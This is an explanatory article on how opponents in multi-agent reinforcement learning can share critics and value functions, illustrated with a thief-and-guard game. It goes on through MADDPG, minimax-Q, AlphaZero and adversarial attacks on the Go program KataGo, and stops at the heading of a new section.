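# Shared critics and value functions between opponents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

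## What is a critic, and what can opponents share?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, as teammates, opponents, or something in between. Rewards are noisy and often arrive late, so many methods train a critic alongside the agent's decision rule. The critic estimates how much reward the agent will receive from the present point on, and the agent learns by comparing that estimate with what happened.

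A team can use one critic for all its members because they have the same goal. It is less clear what a shared critic would mean for opponents, such as two chess players who want opposite results from the same position. Researchers still let opponents share parts of a critic to save computation or stabilize training, and whether this does harm depends largely on which parts they share.

### A thief and a guard

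Take a museum with two rooms. Room A holds three coins and room B holds one. Each night a thief enters one room and a guard watches one room, and neither knows the other's choice. If they pick different rooms, the thief takes the coins and the guard loses the same number. If they pick the same room, nobody gains or loses anything. The museum refills the rooms every morning. The thief's *reward* for a night is then:

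| | Guard watches A | Guard watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Thief enters A | 0 | 3 |
| Thief enters B | 1 | 0 |

The guard's reward is the same number with a minus sign.

The *return* is the total reward an agent collects from a given point on, usually with later rewards discounted. Suppose the game lasts two nights and the discount factor is 0.9. A thief who takes three coins on the first night and one on the second has a return of 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9.

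A *policy*, also called an actor, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Suppose both sides start by choosing between the rooms at random, with equal probability. All four cells of the table are then equally likely, and the thief expects one coin a night. The *value function* is the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action, under given policies. For the thief it is 1.9 with two nights to go and 1 with one night to go; for the guard it is −1.9 and −1. These values depend on the policies as well as the game. If the guard always watched room A instead, the thief's value for a single night would drop to 0.5, even though the museum had not changed.

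Actions have values too. On the last night, entering A brings the thief 1.5 coins on average and entering B brings 0.5. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the value of the state, here +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. In their standard textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) write it as $Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q$ is the value of a state and action and $V$ is the value of the state.

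Anyone can work out the values by hand in a game this small, but in a large game the agents have to estimate them from play. A *critic* is such a learned estimate, usually a neural network, used to train a policy.

### Where the critic enters the update

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Give the thief a single parameter $\theta$, with the probability of entering A equal to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ this is the fair coin. After each night the parameter moves by

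$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size, $R$ the return, $\pi_\theta(a)$ the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, and $b$ a *baseline*, a number subtracted to reduce noise. At $\theta = 0$ the last factor is +0.5 if the thief entered A and −0.5 if the thief entered B. A return above the baseline therefore makes the chosen action more likely, and a return below it makes the action less likely.

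Without a baseline, the four equally likely outcomes of a one-night game produce updates of 0, 1.5, −0.5 and 0 (leaving out $\alpha$), with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.56. Subtracting the thief's value, 1, as the baseline changes the updates to −0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, which keeps the mean at 0.25 but reduces the variance to 0.31. Albrecht and colleagues prove that any baseline that depends on the state but not on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because the action probabilities always add up to one.

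A baseline can therefore be wrong without changing the average update. If a programmer mistakenly uses the guard's value, −1, as the thief's baseline, the thief's average update is still 0.25. The variance rises to 1.31, so the thief learns more slowly, but still in the right direction.

Actor-critic methods rely on the critic more than this. Many replace the full return with the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state, $r + \gamma V(s')$, which is called bootstrapping. Others replace the return with the critic's value for the chosen action. Errors in these terms do not cancel, because both terms generally depend on the agent's action. If the programmer gives the thief the guard's *action values* (−1.5 for the thief entering A, −0.5 for B), the average update becomes −0.25. The thief then learns to make the guard better off, whereas the same mistake only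 adds some noise in the earlier method.

### Equilibria and training regimes

The general setting is a *Markov game*. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function that returns one number per agent. Each agent may observe only part of the state. The museum is a very small Markov game whose state is the number of nights left.

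It is also a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A *general-sum game* has no such restriction, so the players' interests may partly coincide and partly conflict. The museum game would be general-sum if the thief and guard each lost two coins in a scuffle whenever they met in the same room. They would still compete for the coins, but both would have a reason to avoid the scuffle. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward.

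A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If the guard and the thief both choose rooms by tossing a fair coin, they are not in equilibrium, because the thief could earn 1.5 a night by always entering A. In equilibrium, the guard watches A three nights out of four, and the thief enters A one night in four. The thief then earns 0.75 coins a night on average whichever room it enters, and the guard loses 0.75 whichever room it watches. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, every equilibrium yields the same value. In general-sum games, different equilibria can have different values. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two players who earn 10 each if they choose the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on either action is an equilibrium worth 10 to each player, but tossing fair coins is also an equilibrium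 and is worth only 5 to each.

Learning agents do not always find an equilibrium. If the thief comes to prefer A, the guard moves to A, the thief switches to B, and the guard follows. For each agent, the environment keeps changing because the opponent is part of it.

*Self-play*, training an agent against itself or its own copies, also has this problem. It is simplest when the two roles are symmetric. In chess, one policy can play both sides if the program rotates the board by 180 degrees and swaps the colours. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but with hidden information or general-sum rewards it may cycle and produce policies that an opponent can easily exploit. The overview also lists several projects that train language models by self-play.

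A policy needs a critic only while it learns and acts alone afterwards, so designers can give the critic information that the players will not have when they play, such as the other side's observations. This approach is called *centralized training with decentralized execution*. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant paradigm in the field. Amato (2024) writes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that, as far as he knows, nobody has defined it formally. He counts as centralized any information or coordination that is available in training but not in execution. A *centralized critic* takes in the observations or actions of several agents during training.

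### Five things opponents can share

People use "sharing a critic" for at least five arrangements, and they have different consequences.

Opponents can share the critic's **inputs**. During training, the thief's critic might take in which room the guard is watching. For a coin-tossing thief, it will then predict 0.5 when the guard watches A and 1.5 when the guard watches B. The critic still predicts the thief's coins, but with more information. Using these predictions as baselines leaves the thief's average update at exactly 0.25 and cuts the variance again, from 0.31 to 0.25. In larger games, the extra input can raise or lower the variance.

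A more drastic step is to share the **training target**, the number that the critic learns to predict. This gives a *shared critic* in the strict sense, one value estimate that trains more than one agent. The museum has no good candidate for this number. The thief's coins would suit the thief, and the guard's coins would suit the guard. The sum of the two is always zero, so a critic that predicts it can't be used to show either side which action was better. Albrecht and colleagues describe the same difficulty for methods that combine all rewards into one number: adding them makes sense if the goal is to maximize total welfare, but if the goal is an equilibrium, a suitable conversion may not exist.

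Sharing **weights**, the adjustable numbers inside the neural network, is a separate decision. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and the power sector, describes a critic with a shared main body that takes in all the agents' observations and a separate output, or value head, for each agent's estimate. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar critic for games with hidden information, such as a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Its single critic network combines features from all players and outputs a value for each of them. In these designs every player keeps its own prediction, but training one output also changes the shared features that the other outputs use. *Parameter sharing*, using one set of network weights for several roles, can also include the policies. The network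 then needs a label identifying the current role, and Albrecht and colleagues caution that in practice such a label may not be enough to produce distinct strategies.

The parties can also train their own critics and maintain a **running average** of them. With equal weights, the thief's 1 and the guard's −1 average to 0. If the thief's critic has a weight of three quarters, the average is 0.5. Neither the thief nor the guard has a return of 0.5 under these policies. The figure combines their interests in proportions set by whoever chooses the weights.

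Finally, opponents can share the **judge**, the model or person whose verdict determines the reward for both sides. A debate needs a judge, unlike the museum, where the coins determine who won. Even debaters with completely separate critics depend on the same judge, because both critics learn to predict the rewards that follow from its verdicts.

The difference between the first two arrangements follows from how critics are trained. Critics usually learn by minimizing the average squared error $(y - f(x))^2$, where $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ the critic's estimate and $y$ the target. The function that minimizes this error returns, for each $x$, the average of $y over all cases with that $x$. Whose return a critic estimates therefore depends on its target and not on its input, which only determines how finely the critic can distinguish situations.

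This is almost true by definition for a perfect critic with a clean target. In practice, a network only approximates the average, a bootstrapped target contains the critic's own earlier errors, and the policies that generate the data keep changing. When opponents also share weights, averages or judges, the target may be hard to identify.

### MADDPG

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known design in which opponents share only inputs. Its algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), extends a single-agent method, DDPG. In DDPG, the policy outputs one definite action, such as a direction and a force, and the slope of the critic's output with respect to that action indicates which way to adjust the policy.

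MADDPG gives every agent $i$ its own critic $Q_i$. The critic takes in $x$, which in the simplest case is everybody's observations, together with everybody's actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$. It learns to match the target

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward and $x'$ is the situation one step later. $Q_i'$ is a slowly updated copy of the same agent's critic, and the next actions $a_1', \dots, a_N'$ come from slowly updated copies of all the policies. All the critics take the same inputs, but each agent has its own reward and its own critic. Lowe and colleagues note that because each critic learns separately, the agents can have any reward structure, including conflicting rewards.

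One round of training goes as follows. Each agent picks an action from its own observation and adds some random noise for exploration. The program stores the observations, the actions and all the rewards in a memory. For each agent in turn it draws a batch from the memory, computes the targets, and fits that agent's critic to them. It then adjusts the agent's policy along

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

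where $\mu_i(o_i)$ is the action that the policy chooses on seeing $o_i$. The other agents' actions stay fixed, and the policy shifts its own action wherever its own predicted return rises. This is the kind of method in which a critic with the wrong target would reverse the learning, so it matters that the target is $r_i$.

Lowe and colleagues gave the critic the opponents' actions for two reasons. First, an agent that ignores those actions faces an environment that seems to change whenever an opponent learns, so its stored experience becomes outdated. If the critic takes everyone's actions as input, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on anyone's policy, and old experience stays usable. Second, the extra input reduces noise. In a toy game that gives a reward only if all $N$ players choose 1, and where each player starts with a 50% chance of doing so, they show that a single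 sample points the learning in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$. Most of that uncertainty comes from the other players' choices, and a critic that takes those choices as input removes it.

A drawback is that the target requires the other agents' policies, which a simulator can supply but a real competitor would not. *EU-ETS under attack?* makes this point about markets, where separate critics with only local inputs are closer to how firms operate. Lowe and colleagues partly address this by having each agent learn a model of the others from their observations and actions. This matched the full method's success rate, but they tested it only in a cooperative task.

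### The competitive experiments

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simulated two-dimensional world with small networks (two layers of 64 units, or 128 for the predators and prey). The comparison was plain DDPG, in which each agent's critic ignores the other agents. They pitted the two methods against each other in both roles and averaged the results over 1,000 further rounds after training. Three of the games were these:

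- In *predator-prey*, three slower predators chase one faster prey around obstacles. The measure is how often they touch it per episode.
- In *physical deception*, a team must reach a target landmark that an adversary also wants to reach. Only the team knows which landmark it is, so the team does well to spread out and cover all of them.
- In *covert communication*, Alice sends Bob one of two possible messages, scrambled with a key that only the two of them have, while Eve listens in and tries to reconstruct it. A blind guess is right half the time.

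| Team's method | Adversary's method | Touches, prey 30% faster | Touches, prey 100% faster | Deception with 2 landmarks: team / adversary success | Covert: Bob / Eve success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 0.202 | 94.4% / 39.2% | 96.5% / 52.1% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 | 0.405 | 92.2% / 16.4% | 96.8% / 44.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 | 0.298 | 68.9% / 59.0% | 65.3% / 64.3% |
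| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 0.321 | 74.7% / 38.6% | 92.7% / 67.6% |

In the two middle rows, MADDPG and DDPG play against each other, and MADDPG does better in every contest. MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. A DDPG adversary facing a MADDPG team found the landmark in 16.4% of episodes, while a MADDPG adversary facing a DDPG team found it in 59.0%. Eve stayed near chance whenever Alice and Bob used MADDPG, and did clearly better than chance when they used DDPG.

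Elsewhere in the table, however, DDPG predators made more touches than MADDPG predators (0.298 versus 0.202) when chasing MADDPG prey that moved twice as fast as they did. The predator-prey experiments also used only three random seeds, compared with ten for deception and covert communication, and the tables give averages without any spread, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

The two sides still competed even though each trained with a critic that had full access to the other's observations and actions. The prey still ran and Alice still hid her messages, as the rule predicts for separate targets. The experiments do not show how strong the policies were in absolute terms, because nobody trained a new opponent to find their weaknesses.

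Even a critic that is given the opponent's exact actions estimates returns against that particular opponent, so the policy it trains may be brittle against another. Lowe and colleagues worried that competitors would overfit to one another, so they also trained agents as ensembles of two or three sub-policies, with one chosen at random in each episode. The results showed some sign of overfitting in the single-policy agents. In physical deception, an ensemble adversary spent an average of 5.55 frames at the goal against a single-policy team, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary. In predator-prey, ensemble prey had 0.125 collisions against single-policy predators, compared with 0.201 for single-policy prey.

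These results date from 2017 and come from toy environments. Amato notes that MADDPG itself is no longer widely used, though its ideas, especially the centralized critic, have spread extensively.

### One critic for a team

Cooperative methods use centralized critics in a different way. In the basic version that Amato describes, there is one critic $Q(h, a)$ for the whole team, where $h$ stands for everyone's histories and $a$ for everyone's actions. It predicts the joint reward, and every agent's policy climbs the same estimate. A well-known refinement, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients or COMA, appeared at about the same time as MADDPG. It keeps the single critic but computes a separate advantage for each agent:

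$$A_i(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(h, a_i', a_{-i})$$

The sum is the team's expected return if agent $i$ redrew its action from its policy while the others' actions, $a_{-i}$, stayed the same. The difference isolates agent $i$'s contribution, which is useful in a team, where an agent that contributes little could otherwise get credit for its teammates' work.

Every $Q$ in the formula is the same joint estimate, so the agents don't have separate critics. Suppose the thief's coins are the joint reward in the museum example, and the thief enters A while the guard watches B. The critic's estimate is 3 and the average over the guard's two options is 1.5, so the guard receives an advantage of +1.5 for watching the wrong room. This correctly measures the guard's contribution to the thief's return, but training on it makes the guard more likely to watch B.

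You can't always tell from an algorithm's name which arrangement it uses. In Amato's account, MAPPO, a popular later method with a centralized critic, trains all agents on one joint value, but *EU-ETS under attack?* uses the same name for a critic with a separate value head for each agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints short programs for MADDPG and MAPPO, and the line that computes the error shows what the critic is trained on. The MADDPG program builds its target from `rewards_i`, the rewards of agent $i$. The MAPPO program compares the critic's output with `returns`, so the critic learns to predict whichever returns the programmer supplies.

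## When can one value function serve both sides?

The guard in the last example received an advantage of +1.5 for watching the wrong room because the critic predicted the thief's coins. Flipping the sign of the guard's advantage to −1.5 fixes this, and the same critic then trains the guard to watch the other room. One critic can therefore serve both players, as long as the thief learns to raise the critic's estimate and the guard learns to lower it.

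This works because the museum is a zero-sum game. If $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the two players' rewards, then $r^1 + r^2 = 0$ on every night and for every pair of choices. Discounting the rewards, adding them up and averaging all preserve the minus sign:

$$V^2_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^2_t\Big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^1_t\Big] = -V^1_\pi(s)$$

The same holds for action values. This is true however well the players play, whether they choose actions at random or are in equilibrium.

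Flipping the sign of one side's value gives the other's only if both values refer to the same pair of policies $\pi$, the same discount factor and the same information. Suppose both players choose by coin toss, and the guard is watching A. A critic that receives the guard's choice as input estimates the guard's value at −0.5, while a critic for the thief that lacks this input estimates the thief's value at 1. Each estimate is correct given its inputs, but they add up to 0.5 instead of 0. The gap disappears only on average over the guard's choices. In games with hidden information, a designer who wants to flip the sign should therefore give both sides' estimates the same inputs, which a centralized critic can do.

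### The minimax value

The identity compares two values under fixed policies, but both policies keep changing during training. Game theory defines a value that does not depend on how the current opponent plays.

Suppose the thief enters A with probability $p$. If the guard watches A, the thief earns coins only at B, for an average of $1-p$. If the guard watches B, the thief earns $3p$ on average. A thief who prepares for the worst maximizes the smaller of these two numbers. Raising $p$ decreases the first and increases the second, so the best choice is where they are equal. Solving $1-p = 3p$ gives $p = 1/4$ and an average of 0.75 coins.

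If the guard watches A with probability $q$, the thief can earn $3(1-q)$ in A or $q$ in B, and the guard chooses $q$ to minimize the larger of these. That gives $q = 3/4$ and again 0.75 coins, the equilibrium described earlier. By the minimax theorem, the two calculations give the same number in every finite two-player zero-sum game. This number is called the game's *minimax value*.

With more than one night, each cell of the table has to include the future. Suppose that a thief who runs into the guard on the first night cannot come back for the second. The second night is worth 0.75, or 0.675 after discounting, but only to a thief who is still free. The first night then looks like this:

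| | Guard watches A | Guard watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Thief enters A | 0 | 3.675 |
| Thief enters B | 1.675 | 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of table a *stage game*. Solving it the same way gives $1.675(1-p) = 3.675p$, so the thief should enter A about 31% of the time, and the value is about 1.15. The value function for the second night changes how both players should behave on the first.

### Minimax-Q

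Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this calculation into a learning algorithm called minimax-Q. It uses a single reward function, which one player tries to maximize and the other to minimize. The learner keeps a table $Q(s,a,o)$ with an entry for each state, each of its own actions $a$ and each of the opponent's actions $o$. After a move that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it updates

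$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

and then solves the stage game at $s$ again:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o}\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o)$$

Every entry starts at 1. In the museum, with a learning rate of 0.2 and the second night's value already known, a three-coin theft on the first night would change its entry to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.675 = 1.535. The second formula requires linear programming, a standard method for maximizing under linear constraints. This is unnecessary in games where players take turns, because some deterministic policy is always optimal and the algorithm can compare moves directly.

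Littman tested the algorithm on a simple soccer game in which two players move on a 4-by-5 grid and score by carrying the ball into the correct goal. A player who tries to move into the opponent's square loses the ball to the opponent, so a defender who can predict the attacker's route can block it indefinitely. Littman compared the algorithm with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action and values a state by the action with the highest estimated value. He trained each method for a million steps, once against a random player and once against a copy of the same learner. Then he froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it.

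| Method | Trained against | Wins against a hand-built player | Wins against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% |

The policy that scored best against the hand-built player never won a game against its challenger. Littman attributes the good score to luck, because the policy's defence happened to suit that one opponent. Q-learning searches for deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even with their challengers but fell slightly short, which Littman attributes to incomplete training.

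Minimax-Q needs only one table for both sides, but the two learners in these trials kept separate tables. The best-known programs that share a value estimate came much later and play turn-based games.

### The sign flip in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese chess variant shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one neural network per game, with two outputs. The first is a probability for each possible move. The second, the value head, is a number $v$ that estimates the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the squared error $(z - v)^2$ and moves the probabilities towards the moves a search preferred.

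The network receives the board from the perspective of the player whose turn it is, so $v$ estimates how the game will end for that player. If White wins a game, its positions with White to move get the target +1, and those with Black to move get −1. An extra input gives the player's colour, so the network can still learn that moving first is an advantage.

The perspective switches to the other player after each move, so the search has to reverse a value's sign each time it carries the value back by one move. Suppose White is considering three moves, and the network evaluates the resulting positions, in which Black is to move, at +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1. For White these are worth −0.6, +0.2 and −0.1, so the second move is best. A program without the sign flip would pick the first, which helps Black the most.

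Using one value head for both sides did no visible harm to AlphaZero's play. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion. Sharing also makes better use of the data, because each of AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess gave the value head examples from both sides. Two separate networks, each trained only on its own side's positions, would have had half as many examples each.

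### What goes wrong with separate estimates

A second benefit of sharing is consistency. Suppose two players with separate critics each have a button. If both press, the game moves to a state X. If either refuses, the game ends in a draw, worth 0. X is also worth 0 to both players, but each player's critic estimates its value at +0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing looks worth 0.45 to each player, so both press. Together they appear to gain 0.9 by cooperating, even though one player can gain only what the other loses.

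A shared critic rules this out. If it values X at +0.5 for the first player, it values X at −0.5 for the second, who then refuses to press the button. But the estimate is still wrong, and it may stay wrong for longer. Players with separate critics go to X, where their actual returns add up to zero, so at least one of the estimates has to come down. With a shared critic, the game reaches X only if the second player sometimes presses the button to explore.

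Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, prove that separate estimates can nevertheless work. Their players know very little. Each one sees the state, its own action and its own reward, and may not even know that it has an opponent. Player $i$ keeps two estimates: $\hat q^i(s,a)$, the value of each of its own actions against the opponent's current behaviour, and $\hat v^i(s)$, the value of the state. At every step the player does the following:

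1. It observes the new state $s'$ and moves the estimate for its previous action towards $r + \gamma \hat v^i(s')$. The step size is $\alpha$ divided by the probability of that action, with a cap of 1, so that rarely chosen actions do not lag behind.
2. It chooses its next action with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\hat q^i(s',a)/\tau)$. A high temperature $\tau$ makes the choice nearly random, and a low one favours the action that looks best.
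3. It moves $\hat v^i(s')$ towards the average of $\hat q^i(s',a)$ under those probabilities, with a smaller step size $\beta$.

The two step sizes put the estimates on two timescales. Because the state values change slowly, the stage game at each state stays almost fixed while the players adjust to each other. In the simulations, $\alpha = 1/c^{0.9}$ and $\beta = 1/c$, where $c$ counts the visits to a state. The timescales separate very gradually, and after a million visits $\alpha$ is still only about four times $\beta$.

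The main theorem has two versions. If the temperature falls slowly to zero, and play can reach every state from every other state whatever the players do, then both players' state values converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1. If the temperature stops at some $\epsilon > 0$, a weaker condition on the states is enough, but the estimates may keep an error of up to

$$\epsilon\,\xi\,\frac{2+\lambda-\lambda\gamma}{(1-\lambda\gamma)(1-\gamma)}$$

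where $\xi$ is the largest value over all states of $\log(|A^1||A^2|)$, the logarithm of the number of action pairs, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 1 and $1/\gamma$. For the smaller simulated game (five states, three actions each, $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.0002$), this comes to a little under 0.007 if $\lambda$ is close to 1, with rewards between −1 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the fraction grows from about 15 to about 210, so the guarantee weakens quickly for players who look far ahead.

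### Why the mismatch shrinks

The algorithm does not force the two players' estimates to add up to zero, which Sayin and colleagues list as one of the main obstacles in their proof. They have to show that the game the players perceive becomes zero-sum over time, because general-sum games lack the guarantee that zero-sum games have.

Let $\bar v(s) = \hat v^1(s) + \hat v^2(s)$ be the mismatch at a state. For X in the button game it is 1. Now add the two players' perceived payoffs for some pair of actions in a stage game. Each payoff consists of a reward and a discounted estimate of what comes next. The rewards cancel, and what remains is

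$$\gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2)\,\bar v(s')$$

This is $\gamma$ times the average mismatch one step later, so the perceived stage game can depart from zero-sum by at most $\gamma$ times the largest mismatch anywhere.

The harder step is to get from this table, which neither player ever sees, to the estimates they actually learn. Sayin and colleagues construct a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall as learning proceeds. With it they show that the targets towards which the two state values move have a sum of at most

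$$\lambda\gamma \max_{s'} |\bar v(s')| + \lambda\tau \log(|A^1||A^2|)$$

in absolute value, apart from errors that die out. Since $\lambda\gamma$ is less than 1, the first term is smaller than the largest current mismatch, and the mismatch keeps moving towards something smaller than itself. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1.05$, a mismatch of 1 has a bound of 0.945 after one round of this argument, 0.893 after two and about 0.1 after forty. One round may take a great many visits, because the step sizes keep shrinking. The temperature term sets a floor, which disappears only if the temperature goes to zero.

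In a zero-sum game, training can remove disagreement between separate critics, and using a shared critic avoids it. The proof for separate critics covers tables with one entry per state and action. It does not show how fast the critics converge, and it does not extend to neural networks, where correcting the estimate for one state can change the estimate for another.

### Rewards that do not cancel

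Developers often add bonuses or penalties, known as reward shaping, to speed up learning or discourage some behaviour, and these can easily stop the two sides' rewards from cancelling. If the rewards instead sum to 0.1 at every step of a game that never ends, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the two sides' true values sum to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Flipping the sign of one side's value to get the other's would force this sum to zero, so the two estimates would be off by a combined total of 1.

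An error that is the same for every action might do little damage, but shaping rewards usually depend on the actions. In the version of the museum where both sides lose two coins in a scuffle when they meet, suppose the thief always enters B. The guard loses one coin if it watches A and two if it watches B. A critic for the thief correctly predicts +1 in the first case and −2 in the second. Flipping the signs gives the guard −1 for watching A and +2 for watching B. This counts the thief's loss as the guard's gain, so the guard would learn to watch B, even though it loses more coins there.

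A designer can make the game zero-sum again by rewarding each side by the amount the other is penalized, but this changes the game because each side then has a reason to provoke the other's penalties. Giving each side its own critic or value head is usually simpler. The two sides' values also stop being negatives of each other when their discount factors differ. The coin-tossing thief's value of 1.9 over two nights assumed a discount factor of 0.9, but a guard with a discount factor of 0.5 has a value of −1.5.

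With three or more players, one value function no longer determines everyone's value, even if the rewards add up to zero. If the first of three players has a value of +1, the other two values must add up to −1, but they could be −1 and 0, or −3 and +2. In a zero-sum game with $n$ players, we need $n - 1$ of the values to work out the last one. Two players can also gain together at a third's expense. The exception is a zero-sum game between two teams in which teammates all receive the same reward, where one function is still enough because its sign can be flipped for the other team.

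### A mistake that both sides hold: KataGo

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, negating one side's value to get the other's guarantees only that the two values are consistent, not that they are accurate. The best-documented example of consistent but wrong values comes from the board game Go, where players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's group by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, and its value head estimates the chance of winning.

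Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's network and trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play against KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, which it could do on any position but without access to the weights. Because a randomly initialized player loses every game against a strong one, training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones, and then to versions that searched more deeply.

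The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

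The second adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. KataGo normally plays better when it searches more positions per move, counted in *visits*. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is far stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. Against the unpatched version, it won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million.

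KataGo's value head typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of each game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed more gradually and were less extreme. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

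Self-play could miss such an error because the same value head evaluates the position for both colours. If it wrongly gives the side with the ring a 99% chance of winning, it gives the other side 1%, so the two estimates are consistent. The first side then has no reason to protect the ring and the second has little reason to attack it, so few games would reach the capture that could correct the estimate. The same problem arises in the button game, with a state that one side always avoids. This explanation remains a conjecture, because nobody in these experiments trained a comparable program with separate value networks for the two sides.

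### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each:

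| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Positions from both attacks added, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
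| Same network | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence stopped, or nearly stopped, the attacks it had trained on, but then lost to a variation. The rings look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to defend against. However, the newly trained attacker made almost no progress against the nine-round defence once the defender searched more deeply. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

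The transformer result is evidence against the theory that the ring weakness comes from the type of network. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a hybrid of the two types as a defence, but according to Tseng and colleagues it is still vulnerable to some ring positions, though more robust. They argue that this leaves self-play as a likely cause. Playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave both sides with the same faulty way of judging whether a group is safe.

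The weakness seems to remain after these repairs. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, reports that the Go champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing confusing, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the programs nine stones. His remark is weaker evidence than a controlled match, but it fits the earlier results.

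Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using algorithms that aim more directly at an equilibrium, though they tested neither in Go. The computing power needed to find new attacks is another obstacle. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

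## What does a single critic represent when interests only partly conflict?

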